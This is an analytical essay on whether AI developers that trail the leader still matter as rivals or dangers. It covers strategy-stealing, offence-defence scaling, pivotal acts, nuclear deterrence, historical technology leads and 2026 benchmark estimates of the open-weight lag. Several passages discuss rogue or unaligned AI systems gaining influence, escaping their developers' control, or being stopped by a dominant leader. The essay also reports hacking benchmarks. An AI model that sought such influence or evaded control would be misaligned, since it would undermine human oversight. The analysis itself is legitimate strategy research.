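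The argument requires that people have AI that is as good as the rogue systems and does what they want, and that they use it well. Christiano meant it as a premise for other arguments and accepts that it can fail. People who care less about the far future than an unaligned AI does may lose some influence to it, though he thinks this would happen only once. Others may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time.

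Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the essay, replies that even a one-time loss could remove much of the future's potential value. He also thinks an AI that defers to its users will repeat their mistakes, and that one likely mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answers that users could give the AI broad instructions, such as to acquire influence they can use later, and let it judge which resources are worth having.

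A leader can't protect people from a destructive strategy by copying it. If a follower releases a virus, the leader gains nothing by releasing another. The follower may end up with no more influence than before, but many people will have died. Rogue AI systems also have an advantage in this kind of conflict, because they don't need food or air and can't catch diseases. Strategy-stealing is therefore a good reason to expect a leader to win contests, but a weak reason to expect it to prevent threshold harms.

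### How the balance changes as both sides improve

Whether defenders can raise a threshold in time depends on the field. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between attack and defence can change when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. Some earlier writers treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so that an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences would need $6 million to overcome $2 million. But a country that can afford to wall off only half its border gets little protection, because invaders go round the wall. Doubling the spending closes the gap and gives much more than twice the protection.

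They apply this idea to zero days, software vulnerabilities that the software's makers and users don't know about. Suppose that a program contains N vulnerabilities, that an attacker finds A of them, and that defenders find and repair D of them. If the two sides search independently, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

zero days. The fraction (N − D) / N is the share of vulnerabilities that the defenders have missed.

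The table applies this formula to a program with 100 vulnerabilities. A leader defends the program against a follower and always finds twice as many vulnerabilities as the follower does.

| Vulnerabilities the leader finds | Vulnerabilities the follower finds | Zero days the follower can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 40 | 8 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 |

The leader keeps the same relative advantage throughout, but it becomes less safe until it has found half the vulnerabilities, and safer after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, because growth favours offence at first and defence later. A two-to-one lead gives little protection in the middle of the table, because the follower has about a dozen ways in and may need only one.

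The model assumes nobody introduces new vulnerabilities. In practice programmers add them all the time, and defenders have to find them faster than they appear. The model also assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. If automated tools tend to find the same vulnerabilities, defenders benefit because they can repair any that both sides find.

OD-scaling is likely where a defender can hold any single point it fully covers and has the resources to cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence works this way, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in each other's way if a defender fired enough to block every path. In their model, doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. They leave pathogens for future work. Full coverage against pathogens would be slow because people have to be vaccinated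 one at a time. Pilz and colleagues add that a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker model.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that technology tends to leave the balance between attack and defence roughly where it is, partly using a graph of death rates in conflicts that shows no clear long-run trend. A critic, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agrees that the lack of a trend hints at some kind of stability but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. The objection seems right, since deaths also depend on how often people choose to attack. Nuclear weapons made it far easier to destroy a city, but no state has used one in war since 1945. A long-run average also can't rule out a single event much worse than any before it.

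### Technologies that a few people could use to destroy civilisation

In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Most people would never make one, but a few would, and no city would be safe.

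Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret or solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause a catastrophe if they could.

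A technological lead matters much less in such a world, where the risk depends more on how many actors have passed the threshold than on their rank. If each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others, the yearly risk is 1% with one actor and about 63% with a hundred. The leader can't reduce this risk by becoming more capable unless its capability lets it protect people or stop the others.

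Bostrom has not proved that the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His thought experiment also leaves out obstacles to making real weapons, such as the need for scarce materials and practical skill. AI may help people overcome some of these, but someone who learns how to make a weapon from a follower's model still has to build it. The surveillance proposed as a remedy is also risky, because a system good enough to find every secret laboratory would be very useful to a tyrant, and the leading developer or its government might be best placed to run it.

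### Stopping everyone else

Wei Dai suggested two alternatives in case strategy-stealing fails. The first is to gain a big enough advantage to take over the world and prevent unaligned AI from arising, and the second is to get governments to prevent it together. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that the leader has to do something like the first. He expects that the first dangerous AI whose developer hasn't learned to align it will kill everyone. He estimates that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving.

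On this view, a careful leader that builds only a weak, safe system doesn't protect the world. In Yudkowsky's example, Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he accuses of disdaining safety, catches up and destroys the world six months later. He concludes that the leader must use its AI for a "pivotal act", something that stops anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He uses it to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, not to recommend it. He adds that any AI strong enough to stop every rival is strong enough to be dangerous itself, so no weak pivotal act exists.

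One argument holds that a single developer could cause disaster by building unaligned AGI, however good everyone else's AI is. On this view followers matter a great deal, because the leader has to act before they catch up. Christiano instead reasons that people with most of the resources and AI of their own can contain a rogue system that has few resources. The two views would therefore differ on whether a safe leader has to shut its rivals down. If an AI could kill everyone at once with self-replicating machines, as Yudkowsky thinks, the leader's greater resources would be useless once the attack began. But if the AI first had to acquire money, factories and allies, the leader might have time to notice and outcompete it.

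*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues that the case for forcibly shutting down all other AGI projects is flawed, and that the conclusion harms institutions that endorse it. It could do so by frightening others, since a company that openly planned to disable its competitors would give them and their governments a reason to race harder or attack first.

A commenter under the same essay points out that burning the existing GPUs would not be enough, because people could make new ones. To keep the ban in force and society intact, the developer would have to become the government, take over existing governments or persuade them to go along. An AI that could do all this safely would need very general abilities, and the commenter doubts that building one would be easier than convincing governments. Yudkowsky argues that cooperation only buys time. Even if the powerful actors all refrain, weaker ones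 will eventually be able to build the same thing, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

### How large a lead domination needs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, question whether the leader could dominate anyone. Progress may be continuous enough that an AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of racing seem to imagine instead that, at some level of capability, AI gives a decisive strategic advantage over anyone even one level behind.

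Judging by earlier general-purpose technologies, Ding and Dafoe think a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly to produce them quickly. This matters most in a slow takeoff. In a fast one, a rival twelve months behind might be at level 15 when the leader reached level 30, though the leader would still have to build the weapons.

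Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that rivals would act before they lost. A state could steal the leader's model. They report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. A stolen model could wipe out most of a lead at once if the thief had the chips and skills to run and improve it.

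A state could also sabotage the leader's data centres or strike them with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed using this threat as a deterrent. Under their system, called mutually assured AI malfunction, each state would disable any rival project aimed at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but doubt that it would last. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and developers might eventually no longer need large data centres that an enemy could target. Cyberattacks have rarely caused severe, precisely targeted damage, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. If the leader's AI made its networks much harder to attack, a rival would have only missiles left, and a mistaken guess about what was happening inside a data centre could start a war.

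A follower can use these methods only while they still work, and only if it knows that it is losing. An intelligence explosion lasting a few months might leave it very little time to realise this and act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an explosion could quickly produce a large lead, but they think it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. If the leader did lose control, neither it nor any other human group would hold the decisive advantage.

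### Why nuclear weapons keep a weaker state relevant

A state with nuclear weapons can remain a rival after it has fallen far behind in technology, because deterrence mostly depends on passing a threshold. Enough of the state's weapons must be able to survive a surprise attack to destroy the opponent's cities in return, even if the opponent has more weapons or more advanced ones. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. Better tanks and aircraft don't protect the opponent's cities from it. To escape deterrence, the leader would have to destroy the weapons before launch, cut them off from their commanders or shoot them down in flight.

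AI might help with all of these. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI-based intelligence could locate missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could attack them or their command systems very quickly. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects the advantage from superintelligence to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He suggests robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

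The missile model in Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper gives an idea of what this would require. If the interceptors all have the same chance of hitting, and the defender shares them equally among the incoming missiles, then

missiles that get through = missiles fired × (chance that an interceptor misses)^(interceptors per missile).

Suppose a weaker state launches 300 warheads and each interceptor misses 20% of the time. With two interceptors for each warhead, about 12 warheads get through on average. With four, the average is about 0.5, so there is still a fair chance that at least one city is destroyed. Thousands of interceptors per warhead would bring the number almost to zero, but only if each interceptor fails independently. If none of them can tell a warhead from a decoy, a thousand can fail for the same reason. The leader could not fully test such a system before relying on it, and the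 weaker state might deliver a bomb by ship or lorry instead.

A leader therefore needs near certainty, while the weaker state may react to suspicion alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the mere impression that an opponent can find a state's weapons could undermine deterrence. A state that feared losing its arsenal might put it on high alert or use it early, so the follower might be most dangerous just as its deterrent began to fail.

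A follower's threat to destroy cities with nuclear weapons is believable if the follower faces conquest, but less so if it is only losing its export markets. A leader cannot use its own nuclear weapons to deter a rogue system or a small terrorist group, which may have no territory to lose.

### What a defensive leader needs besides capability

A leader with better AI still needs legal authority to protect everyone from what a follower's model will be able to do in twelve months. A company that finds a vulnerability in a hospital's software can warn the hospital but usually can't install the repair itself, and it has no right to enter a competitor's data centre. A government can do more within its own borders, but abroad it needs the other state's consent or some means of pressure, such as sanctions or force.

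The leader also has to detect the danger. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a small virus laboratory or someone running a published model on a few machines is much easier to conceal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that international agreements on AI would need ways to verify compliance and strong penalties for violations.

Defences must then reach the people they protect in time, and better AI may not speed this up much. If, a year from now, the follower's model will be able to guide a novice through making a virus, the leader's AI might design a vaccine within a week. But if trials then take four months, building the factories five and vaccinating the population six, the vaccine arrives about three months late. Designing it in a day would save only six days. These figures are invented, but they show why a leader with far more capable AI can still have too short a head start.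 Software repairs can spread much faster, though only to machines whose owners install them.

Finally, the leader must be willing to intervene. It may fear that force would start a war, or it may protect only its own customers or citizens. Amadori and colleagues describe some supporters of the dominance doctrine who hope to avoid force by offering rivals a deal. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence if they accepted limits on who could develop it. A follower's model might already be dangerous by then.

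### Four combinations of gap and field

The table combines the size of the capability gap with the balance between attack and defence in a given field. It covers only followers that nobody has yet stopped and that have no nuclear weapons, since nuclear weapons would keep a state relevant in all four cases.

| | Field that favours defence | Field that favours offence |
|---|---|---|
| Small capability gap | The follower remains a rival, because neither side can easily overcome the other. It can do serious harm only where people have not put defences in place. | The follower is both a rival and a danger. Either side can badly hurt the other, and a small edge may be decisive for whichever strikes first. |
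| Large capability gap | The follower is no longer much of a rival, and it can do little harm to anyone whom the leader's defences have reached. | The follower would lose a contest but can still do great harm once it passes the threshold. The leader can prevent this only by stopping the follower first or persuading it to hold back. |

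## Historical cases of technological leads

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that since industrialisation began, a lead of about thirty years had been enough for its holder to dominate everyone else, and that a takeoff would cut this to between four months and three years. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years but did not stop the Soviet Union from catching up.

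### The thirty-year lead

Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. He describes such leads using Elo ratings from chess, in which a player 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, and guesses that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Most of his evidence is military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. Small industrial nations also defeated much larger empires.

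No state had a thirty-year lead over its nearest rivals. Kokotajlo thinks any great power of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted, so followers only a few years behind were enough to restrain the leader. England used laws to try to keep its early industrial inventions at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise.

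Christiano expects AI progress to be 10 to 100 times faster than progress during the Industrial Revolution, so a thirty-year lead in that era corresponds to a lead of about four months to three years in AI. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would then be able to take over the world at 30% or more. A twelve-month lag corresponds to 10 to 100 years of industrial-era progress, and it reaches thirty years only if AI progress is at least thirty times faster. Kokotajlo equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives 5 to 50 years.

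In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the claim that the leader has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead, because it rested on his mistake about hoarded ideas. He kept the thirty-year comparison and the claim that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common in technology and could occur in AI, but admitted that he had not investigated either in any detail. His corrected model seemed to conflict with his reading of history, in which power has become increasingly concentrated, and he could not explain why.

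One reader objected to the comparison between 1939 and 1910. The reader argued that Germany's army in 1939 depended on imported fuel and materials that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks would have run out of petrol on the way through western Europe. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed and then used the industry there. The reader replied that the factories of 1910 couldn't produce enough fuel and steel of the right quality, and Kokotajlo conceded that he might be wrong. The objection is strong, because comparing ships or planes shows which would win a fight but not whether a country could replace its losses.

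The same reader pointed to Afghanistan. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country were left over from a war that had ended in 1989, yet the invasion ended in political defeat. Another reader objected that the thirty-year figure comes from countries that were already very large, and that a company or a small state would need a longer lead because it has much further to grow before it can take over anything. Kokotajlo liked this point. He thought the Estonia of 2020 could probably conquer the world of 1920, but was less sure about the world of 1970.

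### How long the nuclear monopoly lasted

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, a lag of just over four years. American analysts had expected the lag to be about twice as long. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the office responsible for the American estimates thought in October 1946 that the Soviet Union might produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and it repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test. British intelligence came closer with a forecast of January 1951.

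American analysts believed that the Soviet Union had too little uranium ore. Prewar geological surveys had found no rich deposits there, and the United States and Britain had taken control of sources abroad. But in early 1947, an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American factories made only three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for making uranium metal, and the quantity suggested that the Soviets could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts trusted the geological figures instead and concluded that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor. Using the American project as a timetable, they calculated that January 1950 was the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested their first bomb four months before that date.

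American forecasters who overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb wrongly assumed that it would repeat the American path, as followers do in the simplest growth models. The Soviet Union could skip part of that path because it knew for certain that a bomb would work. It also had spies, German scientists, and information that the Americans published after the war.

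According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Department of Energy, spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on detailed designs, and another physicist there, Theodore Hall, supplied information that helped confirm them. The first Soviet bomb was almost identical to the one the Americans had tested in 1945. A 1950 newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, cites the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who thought Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years. If these estimates are right, the lag without espionage would have been five to six years, and the spies shortened it by a fifth to a third.

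Kokotajlo draws the opposite lesson from the same case, because the Soviet Union still needed four years to catch up despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. Even with a stolen design, the Soviets had to obtain uranium and build reactors and factories, whereas the thief of a finished AI model would mainly need chips.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American scientists had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He took this as a sign of secret weapons work and wrote to Stalin to warn him. Kokotajlo expects the leading AI companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff, and their rivals could interpret that silence the same way.

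### Why the United States did not stop the Soviet bomb

In June 1946 President Truman wrote "drop one on Stalin" in a note to himself. Bas and Coe (2012) quote the note in *Arms Diffusion and War* and report that senior members of his administration seriously considered a preventive attack. The mathematician John von Neumann, an adviser to the American defence think tank RAND, strongly supported preventive war. According to an account quoted in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, he believed war would be inevitable once the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes a plan to build up the American arsenal, then threaten the Soviet Union and use force only if the threat failed.

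Others wanted to give up the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1946, the same month as Truman's note, the American representative Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union answered with its own plan a few days later, and the negotiations had failed by the end of the year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) argues that mistrust and conflicting interests around the world were more than enough to make the talks fail. By mid-1946 the American government had lost any hope it had in them.

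Historians disagree about why the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor prepared to. Some stress practical obstacles. The country had sent most of its soldiers home, the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe, and there were too few bombs and aircraft to cover the Soviet targets. The United States also knew too little about the Soviet nuclear programme to destroy it with a few precise strikes. Others stress moral objections, because American leaders expected the public to reject an unprovoked attack that would probably kill millions of civilians.

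Bas and Coe think that the Americans may also have believed they had plenty of time. In their model, a leader that waits can expect to lose, in each period,

λ × (p₁ − p₂).

A country that alone has a weapon risks losing its advantage if it waits while a rival develops the same weapon. War becomes more likely as this expected loss grows relative to the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival's success would cut the leader's chance of winning a war from 90% to 50%. If the rival has a 5% chance of succeeding next year, waiting lowers the leader's expected chance of winning by 2 percentage points. If the rival has a 75% chance, waiting lowers it by 30 points. American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to get the atomic bomb until about 1951, so they could put off both a war and the expense of preparing for one.

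After the Soviet nuclear test and the outbreak of the Korean War, the United States massively expanded its military in two years. Bas and Coe argue that it could have done the same between 1946 and 1948, which weakens the claim that preventive war was too expensive. They accept that their model can't prove that expectations mattered more than material or moral costs, since the evidence fits all three explanations.

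Whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage depends on which explanation is right. If it had too few bombs to win without unbearable losses, its monopoly on the bomb did not let it dominate anyone. If moral objections held it back, it had the advantage and chose not to use it. If it was waiting for the threat to come closer, it could probably have built a decisive advantage but misjudged how long the opportunity would last. The case is therefore weak evidence that a leader with overwhelming power would show restraint.

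To encourage the United States to underestimate its nuclear program, the Soviet Union hid its progress, avoided provoking a war while it was behind, and delayed its first test until it had enough material for more bombs. Bas and Coe write that it became much more aggressive once it had nuclear weapons, and cite its support for North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The United States still had far more bombs, but Soviet nuclear weapons had already changed the risks both sides could take.

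### When the holder of a lead did use it

In the early nineteenth century, European trading and whaling ships began to stop regularly on the northern coast of New Zealand. The Māori tribes there obtained muskets first and began to raid tribes further south. The Musket Wars that followed lasted almost thirty years, and tribes with guns killed, enslaved or drove out neighbours who had none. By some estimates, the Māori population fell by more than a quarter.

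Muskets made attacks less dangerous for the attackers, who no longer had to fight at close range, but Bas and Coe's account includes several other causes of the fighting. The northern tribes had a lead because they lived where the ships landed and had goods that Europeans wanted, not because they had invented anything. European traders also brought potatoes, which kept well enough to feed warriors on long raids. The tribes had long been rivals, though their earlier fighting had usually been brief and local.

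Bas and Coe argue that the tribes with guns attacked because they expected to lose their advantage soon. European ships would land elsewhere and sell guns to other tribes, and nobody could prevent this. American officials in the 1940s, by contrast, expected their advantage to last longer. If this explanation is right, a leader is most tempted to use its advantage when it sees a follower close behind, so a twelve-month lag could be more dangerous to the follower than a ten-year one.

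In New Zealand's Musket Wars, Māori tribes with a lead in muskets dominated their neighbours, but different tribes were dominant in different regions and periods, and none came to rule the whole country. The wars also indirectly made it easier for Europeans, who had a larger technological lead, to settle there in great numbers in the 1840s.

Followers can also have a motive to attack before anyone has the new technology. Bas and Coe apply their model to the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel was much closer to a nuclear weapon than Egypt. On one account, which many historians dispute, Israel interpreted Egyptian troop movements as preparation for an attack on its nuclear programme and struck first. If that account is correct, Egypt's position as the follower helped cause the war even though neither country yet had a usable bomb.

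### Limits of the comparison

None of these technologies sped up its own improvement. Industrial machinery came closest, because machine tools made better machine tools, but people still did the inventing. These cases therefore can't show what happens when a constant lag in time produces a rapidly growing gap in capability. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949 by matching the 1945 bomb, but an AI developer that matched a four-year-old model might achieve much less.

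Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons stops rising once a state has a second-strike capability, but they see no obvious level at which AI's strategic value would stop rising. This makes nuclear weapons a weaker comparison for judging whether lagging AI developers still matter as rivals, though not for judging whether they still matter as sources of danger.

Another problem with Kokotajlo's scaling from thirty years to a few months is that a state can do more than invent things in thirty years. It can also build fleets, train armies and find new supplies of fuel. If AI speeds up research a hundredfold but construction only twofold, the lead needed for conquest may shrink much less than a hundredfold. The historical cases can't settle this, because research never outpaced production by that much in any of them.

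Followers may also choose to stop. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes this mainly to the vast majority of states choosing not to build them. Restraint would probably be harder with AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is already a major commercial technology, developed mostly by private companies, and that entering the field is easier than starting a nuclear programme was. Giving up AI might also mean giving up a large part of a country's future economy, which was not true of nuclear weapons.

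The cases are also few, and writers chose them for a purpose. Kokotajlo's ships and aircraft come from fields where the newer weapon wins easily, while Afghanistan suggests a different conclusion. Bas and Coe picked muskets and nuclear weapons because both greatly changed the balance of power, and they write that most new military technologies have only modest effects. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear years as close to a single observation, whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how officials formed beliefs and made decisions, and putting less weight on how the episode ended.

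## Benchmarks: how far behind the followers are

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but there is no comparable event for measuring the gap between AI models. Researchers instead compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with checkable answers. In 2026, most of these comparisons put the strongest open-weight models three to ten months behind the leaders.

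Nearly all benchmark estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models, so people often use the same figures to estimate how far China trails the United States. The two comparisons aren't quite the same, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Alibaba, for instance, publishes the weights of many models but sold Qwen3-Max only as an online service.

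The followers also include American companies, which are much closer to the leader. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 156 to 167, so the order of these four is uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. A leader that pulled away from the open-weight developers would therefore still have several rivals within a few months of it, unless it pulled away from them too.

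### Turning scores into months

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page by yaroslavvb (2026), measures the lag in the usual way. It takes the follower's score, finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two release dates. The scores come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and tests them mostly in English text, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

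In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on this index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

Because new models arrive one at a time, a follower's score often falls between those of two earlier models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). Its lag is just over eight months counting from GPT-5 and five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro.

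Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates all the scores. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, it counts as having caught up. This test is generous, since a model that is probably somewhat worse can still pass. The average lag is four months, or six if the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's.

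The capability gap over the same months averaged 8 points. Epoch AI reports on another page that the leading score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would make 8 points worth about seven months. Epoch also compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same set of scores can therefore support a lag of four, six, seven or more than eight months, depending on the conversion, so any lag figure should be given with the rule used to calculate it.

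### One model and five answers

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro. AI Central's *A week of new models* reports that DeepSeek's own technical paper placed the model three to six months behind the frontier.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and published its results in May. It noted that DeepSeek's reported scores would make the model about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out roughly two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

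CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five fields: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro 800, so the odds are about twelve times as high for GPT-5.5. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

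The single score hides large differences between tests, as these results from CAISI's evaluation show.

| Benchmark | What the model must do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer hard science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Solve unfamiliar abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
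| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Break into deliberately vulnerable software | 71% | 32% |

V4 Pro almost matches GPT-5.5 on the tests at the top, where both models are close to full marks or the questions have been public for some time. It is far behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, and on the ARC puzzles, which only a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI chose its tests before it had the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look bad, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report.

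The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks at four levels, from work that a data analyst with little security training could do to work that usually takes ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also let the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in hacking when it came out.

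GLM-5.2, which AISI considered the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time, was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated network. On the network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses its way in a long task. Either weakness would limit a follower's model attacking on its own, but a person using the model could make up for the second more easily.

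### The estimates side by side

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published another estimate in September 2026. It used measurements by METR, a research nonprofit that scores models by the length, in human working time, of the tasks they complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla fitted trends to these data and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla also calculated that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months and then take the lead. Few people expect that, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the fit. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

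Two of Epoch AI's later results cover narrower abilities. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October 2026, Epoch published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which finds that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

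An analysis examined nine public and eight private benchmarks separately. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same.

| Estimate | Date | Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day | General index | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests unpublished | About 8 |
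| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General index | 3.4 |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Seventeen-benchmark analysis | 2026 | Best open-weight models | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Seventeen-benchmark analysis | 2026 | Best open-weight models | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Best open-weight models | Length of task completed | 4.4 |
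| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from whether developers could see the tests. Epoch warns that its four-month estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. In the seventeen-benchmark analysis, the lag was nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones.

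Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions from a Chinese developer often run its model on another company's servers, which lowers the score if those servers are badly configured. Testing a closed model on its maker's servers, however, gives the maker the questions. To avoid badly configured servers, CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. It still found an eight-month lag, so faulty servers probably don't explain most of the difference.

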